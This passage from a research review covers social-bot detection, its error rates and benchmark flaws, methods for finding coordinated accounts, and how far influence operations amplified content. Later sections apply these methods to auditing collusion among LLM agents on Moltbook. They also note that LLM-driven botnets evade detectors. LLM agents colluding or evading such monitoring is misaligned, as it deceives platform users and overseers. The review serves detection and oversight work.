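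When bots are rare, most flags are false, as the earlier example showed, and the false flags also distort the count of bots. Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 accounts are bots and that a test catches 90% of them, but wrongly flags only 5% of people. That 5% is realistic. In a study of tweets about masks, which Gallwitz and Kreil cite, L. He and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen accounts and found no bots, but Botometer had flagged 29 of them (5.8%).

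The test will flag 90 bots and 495 people, so about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. A researcher who counts flags will report that 5.85% of accounts are bots, nearly six times the true share. If there were no bots, the test would still flag 5% of accounts. If the number of bots doubled to 200, the flags would rise only from 585 to 670, so a real change would be easy to miss.

In principle, a researcher can correct for this. If *q* is the share of accounts flagged, *s* the share of bots that the test catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, then the true share of bots is (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the example, (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives the correct share, 0.01. Knowing the error rates is enough, so Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they say that one must know the prevalence beforehand.

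But the error rates have to be right for the population being studied, and Botometer's varied widely. In the same month, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of Congress and 35.9% of dpa's staff. Even small mistakes matter. If the researcher in the example believed *f* was 4% rather than 5%, the formula would put bots at 2.2%, more than double the truth. With an *f* of 6%, the estimate would be negative.

### The builders' reply

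Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), another pair of critics, ran a more systematic test and reached a milder verdict. For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science*, they had Botometer score 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to American and German politicians, to bots that were mostly open about being bots, and to bots and people from the builders' labelled data. The researchers then weighted the sample so that bots made up 15% of it.

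At a threshold of 0.76, 59% of the accounts the tool flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of the bots. Bots made up 15% of the sample, so these figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the people. If bots had made up 1% of the sample, only about 8% of the flags would have been right. When the people were German politicians, only about 24% of the flags were right and the tool missed 90% of the bots, even though bots again made up 15% of the sample.

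The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2% of the mainly English-language bots that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had collected scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, compared with 0.6% of the US politicians. A study that scored its accounts on a single day could therefore have produced a different list of bots if it had scored them a week later.

Botometer's builders replied in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that the tool made mistakes but thought the critics had probably overstated the false positives, because politicians' media teams often schedule posts with software and some of the flagged accounts might really have been partly automated. The critics had the better evidence on this point. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then looked at all 27 politicians the tool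 had flagged at that threshold. One had linked her Facebook page to Twitter so that her posts appeared on both, and most of the others had hardly tweeted.

The builders also objected that the critics had left out suspended accounts, which could make the tool look worse than it was. This complaint is reasonable because the worst bots were the ones Twitter was most likely to have suspended.

Their main response was to redesign the tool. They had noticed that people looked fairly similar across datasets, but bots did not. Fake followers could be recognised because they followed far more accounts than followed them, and spam bots because they used promotional adjectives. A random forest trained on one kind of bot tended to miss the others. Version 4 therefore had a separate forest for each kind, plus a general one for recognising people, and used the result from whichever forest had the highest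 confidence.

On six datasets the builders held back from training, the share of bots caught rose from 42% to 84% on average, and the share of flags that were right rose from 52% to 64%. On a combined test set of 9,432 bots and 8,862 people, the new design caught 86% of the bots, and 70% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it also flagged about 39% of the people. The share of flags that are right depends on how common bots are, and more than half of the test accounts were bots. With the same error rates in a population with 15% bots, only about 28% of flags would be right. The builders later added these datasets to the training data, so the released version may have done better on similar accounts.

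Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bot. The builders count any account that software partly controls, while Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. A party branch that automatically reposts from Facebook might be a bot by the first definition but not the second. But the woman who once wrote to Microsoft is not a bot by any definition. Varol (2023) argues in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that researchers need to resolve these differences in definition before they can properly estimate the number of bots.

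In their 2024 chapter, Yang and colleagues advise against picking an arbitrary threshold. If researchers must use one, they should check that their findings hold across several choices. Yang and colleagues think it is more informative to compare the full distributions of scores in two groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already warned against such comparisons, because samples with the same share of bots produced differently shaped distributions, and so did different groups of people. Both groups of researchers agree that the best remedy is to hand-label some accounts from the population under study.

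Yang and Menczer (2022) add that even an exact count of fake accounts would do little about misinformation, because people spread so much of it. They found well-known, verified accounts openly spreading false claims about Covid-19.

### One question, 98% accuracy

Botometer and its rivals scored well in tests but often failed on real accounts. To find out why, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined the test data in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They tried to sort the standard collections of labelled accounts using very small decision trees, with at most four levels.

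On one of the most popular collections, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" sorted bots from people with 98% accuracy. The people in this collection came from an earlier project on using Twitter to track natural disasters, so they had all tweeted about earthquakes. On another, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best published system. The researchers who made that collection had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

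A complicated classifier can also learn such shortcuts without anyone noticing, because its reasoning is spread over hundreds of trees or millions of numbers. Hays and colleagues use the earthquake question to show how little a high score on that collection proves. They don't recommend it as a bot detector.

They then trained larger forests on one collection and tested them on another. Most did about as well as guessing. Training on all but one collection and testing on the one left out didn't help much. The average of the share of bots caught and the share of people correctly identified was usually between 52% and 62%, where 50% is chance. The exceptions, at 77% to 84%, were collections that shared accounts with the training data or came from the same research groups.

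Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, reply to both Hays's team and Gallwitz and Kreil. They include makers of Botometer and of the earthquake collection, so they are not neutral, but they make some good points. Bots in a botnet, a group run by one operator, resemble one another, so any honest sample of them will have quirks. Researchers cannot draw a representative sample of bots because they don't know which botnets remain hidden. Specialists had also been warning for years that detectors did poorly on unfamiliar bots.

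The argument about botnets doesn't explain the earthquake case, however, because there the people rather than the bots shared the quirk. The two sides disagree less than they seem to on the main practical question. If a representative sample is impossible, a high score on any existing collection is weak evidence that a detector will find bots nobody has seen before.

Cresci and colleagues make a stronger case when they object to the claim that the whole field is worthless. Gallwitz and Kreil examined one tool and wrote that they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues point to studies that led platforms to remove malicious accounts, and to others whose findings matched the platforms' independent removals. A tool that is useless for estimating how many bots there are can still help find some real ones if someone checks the accounts it flags.

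### When LLMs write the posts

Many of Botometer's clues came from bots' crude writing and behavior, and an operator with an LLM can avoid at least the crude writing. In 2023 Yang and Menczer described a botnet called fox8, whose accounts posted text from a language model. Cresci and colleagues cite that work as evidence that AI-powered bots evade existing detectors. Researchers have also found it harder to collect new examples since Twitter ended free access to its data that year. In simulations such as BotSim, which puts LLM-driven bots into an artificial social network, researchers know for certain which accounts are bots, but a classifier trained on this data may learn patterns specific to the simulation.

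LLMs can also detect bots. In *MAG-Bot*, Zhao and Qi (2026) give a model a file with an account's profile, activity figures and up to 20 recent tweets, and ask it to decide whether the account is a bot. In their full system, three copies of the model write separate reports on the account's behaviour, its language and whether its profile makes sense. A fourth copy decides from those reports, without access to the file. One advantage over a random forest is that the reports give reasons an auditor can read.

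The test set came from TwiBot-22, a Twitter collection published in 2022, and held 421 bots and 164 people.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of bots caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LLM with the whole file | 58% | 60% | 0.67 |
| MAG-Bot | 70% | 83% | 0.80 |
| XGBoost (decision trees, no LLM) | 73% | 96% | 0.84 |
| Answering "bot" every time | 72% | 100% | 0.84 |

F1 combines the share of bots caught with the share of bot flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Zhao and Qi report the first three rows; the last follows from the make-up of the test set. Their simple baseline always answered "human" because most training accounts were human, and it scored 28%. A score of 70% looks impressive next to that baseline, but not next to a rule that calls every account a bot.

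MAG-Bot's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 100 of the 164 people. In a population with 1% bots, fewer than 2% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. It catches more bots than the single LLM, partly because Zhao and Qi rewrote the instructions so that little activity, few followers and a thin profile could count toward a verdict of "bot". Sparse accounts like these were a large part of Botometer's false positives. Zhao and Qi acknowledge that the change led to more mistakes about institutions and about real people with narrow interests.

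The showcase example for MAG-Bot is an account with a plausible name, a location in Tel Aviv and fewer than ten tweets, including a thank-you to someone named Josh and news of a paper. The single LLM classified it as a person, while MAG-Bot classified it as a bot, which matched the label. But an academic who rarely tweets would look the same, and given what Gallwitz and Kreil found among flagged accounts, there may be as much reason to doubt the label as the account. The data was also collected before LLM-written accounts were common, so it can't show how well MAG-Bot would detect them.

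### Labelling LLM agents one by one

Most accounts on Moltbook are supposed to be automated, so an auditor would look for something else, such as collusion. The same arithmetic applies. If none of the 184,909 agents that De Marzo and colleagues counted were colluding, a classifier with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 9,200 of them.

The auditor could subtract the expected false positives, as in the worked example, but would first need to measure the error rate on Moltbook itself. Measuring a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 agents that the auditor knows to be innocent. If the true share of colluders is around 1%, even that isn't precise enough to distinguish 1% from none. Reviewing a random sample of the agents directly may be a better use of the same effort, and it would also find colluders that the classifier missed.

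Planting colluders in an experiment would give researchers reliable labels. But if the colluders all run on the same model with similar instructions, a classifier can score almost perfectly just by recognising wording that comes from the model or the instructions. Testing the classifier on colluders that another team built with other models would expose this problem.

Short activity records will probably cause trouble too, because so many Moltbook accounts were active only briefly. Botometer gave a new account with a single tweet nearly the highest possible bot score. A classifier for agents would do better to return no verdict when it has so little data. Auditors will also need to recheck scores whenever they update the classifier or an operator changes an agent's model, because either change can move agents across a fixed threshold even if their behavior stays the same.

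Some collusion won't show up in any single agent's record, however good the classifier is. Yang and colleagues note that coordinated accounts often look normal individually, and that finding them requires comparing accounts. Fourteen agents that each recommend the same cryptocurrency once a day may all pass an individual check.

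## How were accounts that act together found?

Researchers can sometimes recognise a group of bots even when each bot looks like an ordinary user. Echeverria and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, describe a case they found by accident. They had collected 6 million randomly chosen English-speaking Twitter accounts and were mapping the 20 million tweets from these accounts that included a location. Most came from densely populated places, but some were thinly scattered across two huge rectangles, one over North America and one over Europe and North Africa, including the seas, deserts and frozen land inside them. The sides of the rectangles ran exactly along lines of latitude and longitude.

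When the researchers read the tweets from these empty places, they found many random quotations from Star Wars novels. None of the 3,244 accounts responsible had written more than 11 tweets or mentioned another user, and all of them tweeted from the Windows Phone app, the source of only 0.02% of tweets. Their ID numbers fell in a narrow range that Twitter had assigned between 20 June and 14 July 2013.

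Echeverria and Zhou used these shared features and a simple text classifier to search the 14 million English-speaking accounts in that range, and found 356,957 Star Wars bots. The search did not use locations, so the map provides a separate check on the results. Of the 1.2 million tweets from these accounts that had a location, all but 38 fell inside the rectangles.

Individually, the bots gave little reason for suspicion. Their sentences came from novels, so they read like human English. They tweeted too rarely to look like spammers, posted no links and followed few accounts, and some had profile pictures. Their operator had probably added the false locations to make them look more human. A single tweet from the open sea could come from someone on a ship, but real users would not spread a million tweets evenly over two rectangles.

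The discovery depended on luck and on mistakes that another bot operator could avoid. Echeverria and Zhou point out that most people don't tag their tweets with a location, so bots don't need to either. Other researchers looked for ways to find shared behaviour deliberately.

### Linking accounts by what they share

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that needs no labelled examples of bots or people. It rests on the assumption that authentic users act largely independently of one another, so a surprising similarity between accounts is evidence of coordination. The method has these steps:

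1. Form a conjecture about what coordinated accounts would do. For example, one operator with many accounts might post the same images from all of them.
2. Choose a trace that would reveal this, and leave out accounts with too few such traces to judge. Some traces need processing first. Twitter gives an image a new address each time someone posts it, so Pacheco and colleagues compared the images' colours instead.
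3. Build a network that links each account to every trace it left, such as each image it posted.
4. Give popular traces less weight, because many unrelated people share them.
5. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and link the accounts directly, with stronger links between more similar accounts.
6. Remove the weak links.
7. Find the clusters, which are groups of accounts that are still connected.
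8. Read what the accounts in each cluster posted, to check whether they were really coordinated and what they were doing.

The Jaccard coefficient is a simple measure of how similar two accounts are. It is the number of traces that both accounts left divided by the number that either left. If two accounts posted eight different images between them, and four of those appear on both, their similarity is 4/8 = 0.5.

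The Jaccard coefficient gives all traces equal weight. To make rare traces count for more, researchers often weight each one by its inverse document frequency. In its simplest form this is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that left the trace. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 shared gets a weight of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while a link that 10 shared gets ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

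They then multiply each weight by the number of times the account used the item, and compare the two resulting lists of numbers by their cosine similarity. If one account has the values *x*ⱼ and the other *y*ⱼ for each item *j*, this is

Σ*x*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / (√Σ*x*ⱼ² × √Σ*y*ⱼ²).

Suppose two accounts have each shared the popular link once, and each has also shared a rare link that the other has not. Without weights, their cosine similarity would be 0.5. With weights, it is 0.69² / (0.69² + 6.9²), or about 0.01. If they had shared the same rare link, the similarity would be 1 with or without weights.

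### Five searches on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of trace.

| Trace | Data | Links they kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles (@names) | 54 million log records with 1.9 million handles | All pairs that had used the same handle | 7,879 accounts trading handles |
| Images | 31,772 tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests | The most similar 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
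| Hashtags | Three months of tweets around the 2018 US midterm elections | All pairs with the same sequence of hashtags on the same day | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets | 11,669 accounts tweeting about the White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria | The most similar 0.5% | Clusters for and against the group |
| Posting times | 887,239 accounts tweeting about 25 cryptocurrencies | The most similar 0.5% | Clusters promoting coins, along with spam and advertising |

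Twitter accounts can trade handles because an account keeps its permanent ID when it changes its handle, and another account can then take the old one. Anyone who clicks on the handle in an old tweet reaches the new holder. Twenty-three accounts took the handle @GullyMN49 within five days in March 2017. The handle had been in the news in 2015 for an offensive tweet about President Obama, and the researchers suspect that someone was trying to keep the persona alive despite complaints to Twitter. Another six accounts shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be collecting political donations from both sides.

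The hashtag search can group accounts that haven't conspired. On 22 October 2018, the largest group was 404 accounts that had tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent messages to President Trump when someone died from gun violence. The accounts used the same hashtags because the app had written their tweets. Their owners may have had nothing else in common. Similarly, Moltbook agents may act alike because they have fetched the same file.

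In the cryptocurrency data, the researchers found bursts of synchronised tweets about three coins in the week of 15 December 2017, and the coins' prices rose each day after the tweets. They don't claim that the tweets caused the rises, because these markets are volatile. Finding coordinated accounts also doesn't show whether they change what other people see or do.

Handles and hashtag sequences are good traces because two strangers are unlikely to match on them even once. The other three searches depend more on the cutoff. If an auditor keeps the most similar 0.5% of links, some links will remain even if nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues therefore checked accounts in these clusters by hand. They had no statistical test for which links could be due to chance, and named one as future work.

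### How time windows and thresholds change the result

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, object that a fixed cutoff between coordinated and uncoordinated accounts is arbitrary. They studied 11 million tweets from the month before the election, raising the cutoff in small steps and looking for communities at each one. An account's degree of coordination is the cutoff at which it loses its last connection to the rest of the network.

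This avoids an arbitrary cutoff and shows which groups stay together longest. But even the most coordinated accounts may not be suspicious, because some accounts in any set will be more alike than the rest.

Many researchers also count two actions as a match only if they happen within a set time window. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of 125 papers, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) found windows from one second to 11 days long. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) measured how much the window's length matters, using data on 14 influence operations whose accounts were already known. They linked accounts that had reposted the same post within a window, and varied the window from ten seconds to a day.

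The groups found with short windows often consisted almost entirely of accounts from the operation. But some operations seldom produced such groups. An Armenian one almost never did, while one linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates produced them in more than 80% of even the short windows. Longer windows revealed slower operations but also pulled in ordinary users who had reposted the same things. Whether successive windows overlapped made hardly any difference.

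These results probably make the short windows look better than they are. The researchers calculated precision, the share of a group's members that belonged to the operation, only for windows in which the operation's accounts made up most of at least one group. An auditor who doesn't already know which accounts belong to the operation can't pick out those windows.

LLM agents may need a different time window. Moltbook's instructions tell agents to wait at least four hours between visits, so two agents with the same plan could act hours apart, and a one-minute window would miss them. Two unrelated agents would look synchronised if their timers happened to coincide.

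### People coordinate too, and often harmlessly

Coordinated accounts need not be bots. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (Weber and Neumann, 2021) gives an example from the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election. A Twitter user announced a divorce and a move to Pakistan because their partner had voted for Joe Biden. Dozens of other accounts posted nearly the same text with a different destination. A data scientist who examined the accounts found they were not automated. Weber and Neumann can't tell whether this was an attempt to undermine trust in the election or a joke that caught on.

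Pacheco and colleagues calculated bot scores for the accounts in three of their searches, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts scored like people. Such scores are often wrong, so this alone is weak evidence that accounts can coordinate without being automated, but the divorce tweets show that they can. An account can also be automated without coordinating with anyone, such as a weather bot that tweets its own forecasts.

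Coordination need not be harmful either. Fans promote their favourite singer together, and protesters agree on a hashtag. Mannocci and colleagues describe how teenagers used TikTok in June 2020 to organise mass reservations for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend. The rally's organisers expected a large crowd and got rows of empty seats. Whether this was harmful depends partly on one's view of the rally. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the campaign under its rules on "coordinated inauthentic behavior", because the teenagers had not used fake accounts or tried to mislead Facebook's users.

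The survey separates harm from authenticity, which is whether the people behind the accounts present themselves honestly. Some participants in the Arab Spring had peaceful aims but used inauthentic accounts, hiding their identities to avoid government surveillance. Some hate groups coordinate attacks under their own names.

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested whether coordination patterns are enough to identify a disinformation campaign. They collected tweets from ten campaigns that Twitter had exposed and four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, British members of parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen users. For each group, they built networks of accounts that shared hashtags, links, retweets and so on, then trained a classifier on the networks' size and connectivity.

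More than 98% of the classifier's alarms were correct when the test data came from the same campaigns and groups as the training data, but from later dates. With campaigns and groups that were not in its training data, it caught 88% of the campaign activity, but only 60% of its alarms were correct. Campaigns made up a quarter of the cases in that test. When they made up a tenth, 28% of the alarms were correct.

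Some of the false alarms had obvious causes. The classifier wrongly flagged members of Congress as a disinformation campaign when they all tweeted about the State of the Union address in February 2019, and it did the same with British politicians on Remembrance Sunday.

Researchers have to look at what accounts share to separate harmful groups from harmless ones. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2021) went back to the UK election data and analysed the 1% of users who retweeted most. They grouped these users by the tweets they had in common, then ran the tweets and the news articles they linked to through a classifier that detects propaganda. One strongly coordinated political community was spreading a lot of propaganda. A community of grassroots women's-rights activists was also coordinated, but the researchers judged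 it harmless. Their judgement depends on the classifier, which can make mistakes.

### How alike would independent accounts be?

The assumption that authentic users act independently is only roughly true. People who follow the same news retweet the same posts on the same day. An auditor therefore needs to know how much similarity to expect between accounts that share an interest but are not working together.

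Two papers disagree about whether state-backed operations coordinated with each other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, examined accounts that Twitter had linked to governments and reported strategic interaction among thirteen states, including between Russia and Iran. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added ordinary users who had tweeted about the same topics at the same time, and tested whether accounts from two states' operations interacted more, or behaved more alike, than the ordinary users did. None of their 197 tests showed a significant difference.

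The contact that Wang and colleagues saw between the operations' accounts was real, but no more than you would expect from people discussing the same subjects. But Pantè and colleagues haven't ruled out all cooperation between states, because their test compares whole sets of accounts, and a few colluding accounts among thousands would barely affect the result.

LLM agents are probably even less independent than people. Many Moltbook agents run on the same software and follow the same joining instructions, and some run on the same model, so they may behave alike without any contact. A fair comparison group would be agents with the same model and instructions that could not coordinate.

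When no comparison group is available, researchers can build a null model by shuffling the data. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) do this for hashtags, links and retweets in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, a kind of test that Pacheco's earlier paper had left for future work. They list every occasion on which an account used an item, then reassign the items at random. This removes any coordination but preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity. In practice, they approximate the shuffle by drawing items at random, with popular items more likely to be drawn.

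For each pair of accounts, they draw *B* = 100,000 random similarities between accounts with the same activity levels and count how many are at least as high as the pair's actual similarity. If that number is β, the *p*-value is (1 + β) / (1 + *B*). A low value means that two accounts with those activity levels would rarely be this similar if they shared at random.

The similarity between two accounts depends heavily on how active they are. In data on a Cuban operation, two random accounts that had each used ten hashtags typically had a similarity of about 0.2, but if each had used 500, it was above 0.9. Silva and colleagues describe two real pairs that both scored about 0.74. The *p*-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, so the more active pair was less alike than most random pairs with similar activity. A fixed similarity threshold would have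 flagged both pairs or neither.

A shared trace, such as an app, is stronger evidence of coordination when few other accounts have it. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) applies a similar shuffle to the apps that accounts post from, because popular apps make many unrelated accounts look alike. The Windows Phone app was a useful clue to the Star Wars bots because hardly anyone else used it. Most agents on Moltbook use OpenClaw, so its use by two agents is almost no evidence that they are coordinating.

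A low *p*-value for one pair of accounts isn't enough to accuse anyone. Among roughly 800,000 linked pairs in the Cuban data, fewer than 1% had a *p*-value below 0.01, and chance alone could produce that many. Silva and colleagues therefore combine *p*-values. In their best version, they multiply a pair's *p*-values for hashtags, links and retweets, then multiply the results across all of an account's linked pairs, and rank the accounts by the product. Because the pieces of evidence aren't independent, the product isn't a true *p*-value, so they use it only for ranking.

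All of these methods are hard to evaluate. According to Mannocci and colleagues, researchers often inspect the accounts they flagged and judge whether those accounts look coordinated, which can't show how many coordinated accounts they missed. Some test their methods on simulated data. Others, including Silva's team, use lists of accounts that a platform attributed to an influence operation. These lists don't record which accounts worked together, and they presumably contain more of the operations that were easy to find.

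Silva and colleagues tested their ranking on nine such operations. On average, it ranked an account from an operation as more suspicious than an ordinary account about 75% of the time. This rate was close to 100% for a Venezuelan operation and 97% for the Cuban one, but 34% for one of the Iranian operations, below the 50% expected by chance. Shared interests may partly explain these errors, because the null model ignores topics and communities, so ordinary users who care about the same thing can look coordinated.

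The test also left out about half of the operations' accounts, keeping only 4,937 of 9,822. To be included, an account needed at least ten posts with hashtags, links or retweets, and at least ten different items of that kind that enough other accounts had also used. Nearly all the Star Wars bots would have failed, because they had at most 11 tweets each and no links or retweets. The many Moltbook agents that were active only briefly would have failed too.

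## How far did coordinated accounts amplify what others saw?

A group of accounts can post the same link thousands of times without anyone outside the group reading it. An auditor who finds coordinated accounts still has to work out what they achieved, which means measuring four things that people often confuse. Activity is what the accounts themselves do. Reach is how many others see it. Engagement is how those others respond, such as by replying or reposting. Change of belief means that someone thinks, votes or acts differently afterwards.

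The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compares several figures for the agency's audience, none of which measures whether anyone changed their mind. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. Twitter counted 288 million views in two and a half months, many of them by the same people, but only 1.4 million likes, retweets, replies and other direct interactions.

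### How a small group reaches a large audience

The simplest way to spread a post on Twitter was to retweet it, which sent it to all of the retweeter's followers. If some of them retweeted it too, it reached people who had no connection with the coordinated accounts. An account could also reply to someone famous with a link. Few people would see the reply, but the famous person might share the link with millions.

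Ranking systems offer another route, because many sites put the posts with the most votes or replies at the top.

1. A post appears, and the group votes or comments on it within minutes.
2. The ranking system treats this as interest and moves the post up.
3. More readers see it there, and some of them respond.
4. Their responses keep it near the top after the group has stopped.

Early votes matter most when competing posts have few votes. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of agents' behaviour on Moltbook, the forum's feeds rank posts by score, and 53.9% of posts get no upvotes. If score alone decides the order, one upvote lifts a post above more than half of the others. Downvotes on posts come to only 0.6% of upvotes, so they do little to lower a post that didn't deserve its upvotes.

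### Bots and the news on Twitter

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, looked for this kind of early push. They collected every public tweet between May 2016 and March 2017 that linked to 120 websites with a reputation among fact-checkers and news organisations for publishing misinformation. These 13.6 million tweets linked to 389,569 articles. They then ran Botometer, which their own laboratory had built, on a random sample of the accounts responsible. Only 6% scored above 0.5, but these accounts had sent 31% of the tweets. Among the most active spreaders, 33% scored above 0.5.

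Accounts that shared one of the 1,000 most viral articles within seconds of its first appearance tended to have higher bot scores than those that shared it later. High-scoring accounts also tended to mention people with more followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. Accounts that scored as human retweeted the likely bots almost as much as they retweeted each other. Shao and colleagues concluded that bots helped unreliable articles go viral.

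The bot scores are weak evidence for this. Botometer flagged 5.8% of accounts in the mask study, where a manual check found no bots, so a figure of 6% can't establish that any of these accounts were automated, though a few did post a great deal. The timing evidence is also weak because it covers only stories that succeeded. Showing that an early push helps would require comparing them with stories that got the same push and failed. A website that automatically tweets its own new articles would also be among the first to share them, whether or not they went viral.

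*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examines whether bots explain why false stories travel further than true ones. It covers about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, each a chain of retweets from one original tweet about a rumour that fact-checkers had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The researchers compared the spread with and without the accounts that BotOrNot, an early version of Botometer, classed as bots. Bots sped up true and false stories by about the same amount, so the researchers attributed the difference to people. A second bot detector gave the same result.

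These two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bots that speed up true and false news equally don't explain why false news spreads faster, but they may still amplify both a great deal. Shao and colleagues object that the other team overlooked bots that reshare links first posted by people. Deleting such a bot from the data doesn't delete the retweets by people who saw the link because of it, so the supposedly bot-free results still include some of its influence. Similarly, if a poor detector mostly removes the wrong accounts, the results will barely change, whatever the real bots did. The evidence that bots weren't responsible therefore depends on bot scores, even though the finding that false stories spread faster does not.

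In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) examined tweets about France's Yellow Vest protests of 2018 and the Catalan independence referendum of 2017. Their classifier labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots. These accounts retweeted others more than chance would predict, but the accounts that people and bots retweeted most were verified ones, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures. After adjustment for followers and activity, the bots were only slightly more central than ordinary users.

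That classifier probably mislabelled many people as bots, since four in ten is far above the usual estimates for Twitter. This makes the comparison between bots and ordinary users doubtful. The comparison with verified accounts is more reliable because Twitter itself verified them. However, that comparison includes only verified accounts that the classifier also labelled bot-like.

They also tested whether bots were making some news outlets more prominent on Twitter than on the web, and found no correlation when they measured bots as a share of each outlet's retweeters. The outlets that did better on Twitter had more bots retweeting them, but they also had more retweeters of every kind. An auditor who only counts the suspicious accounts around popular posts can wrongly conclude that those accounts made the posts popular.

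### Exposure without persuasion

Eady and colleagues studied Russian accounts that Twitter had already identified, so they didn't need bot scores. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the November election, and obtained a record of how these users voted. They also collected the tweets that could have appeared in each user's feed. These tweets measure potential exposure, since nobody reads everything in their feed.

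One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, an average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably favoured Trump already, had about nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

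By election day, 75–80% of exposures to the Russian accounts' posts came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. The campaign therefore spread well beyond its own followers, but the study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes.

A study that finds no effect may be too small to detect one, so the study also calculated how large an effect its data could exclude. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, it ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. For votes, the estimated effect was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a gain of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points across the electorate, which is smaller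 than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

The data can't show how undecided voters would have responded to heavy exposure, because most of the people who had it were committed Republicans. The study also covers only Twitter. The campaign may have had other effects, such as reducing trust in elections through alarm about Russian interference.

Bots often reach people who already agree with them. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* reports that a small number of bots produced a disproportionate share of the tweets and had many followers between them. But bots promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had a lower estimated impact per bot than other bots, probably because so many of their followers already agreed with them.

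### Where coordinated accounts sit in a cascade

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2022) examined coordinated accounts instead of bots, using tweets about the 2019 UK election. It classed accounts as coordinated if their retweets were unusually similar, and studied 49,331 tweets that these accounts had retweeted but not written.

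Twitter's data link every retweet to the original author, so they don't show who saw a tweet through whom. The researchers assumed that each person saw a tweet through the most recent retweeter they followed. On this assumption, coordinated accounts were closer to the start of the retweet cascade than other accounts. They retweeted after an average of 259 minutes, compared with 354 for other accounts. Each led directly to only slightly more retweets, an average of 0.61 compared with 0.53. Coordinated accounts also appeared mostly in small cascades, which suggests that they mattered little in the largest ones.

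Two measures help separate a campaign's real audience from its own members. The first is the share of a cascade that lies downstream of coordinated accounts, and the second counts only outsiders. In one cascade of 20 accounts, 16 were coordinated. The first measure was 0.37 and the second was zero, so the group was only passing the tweet around among its own members. In another cascade, with 911 accounts, both measures were 0.82, though some of the outsiders might have seen the tweet without the coordinated accounts.

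Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) re-examined these cascades in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* to measure how well the coordinated accounts were positioned. They counted the outsiders who retweeted a coordinated account directly, then calculated the highest count the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions. In larger cascades, the coordinated accounts often reached only about 10% of that maximum.

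The researchers got a different result for influence operations that a platform had exposed. They simulated a message that started from an operation's accounts and had a 30% chance of passing along each link in its retweet network. Most of the Iranian operations, and those from Ecuador and Cuba, spread the message at least as widely as an equal number of centrally placed accounts did. Russian, Chinese and Thai operations generally spread it less widely.

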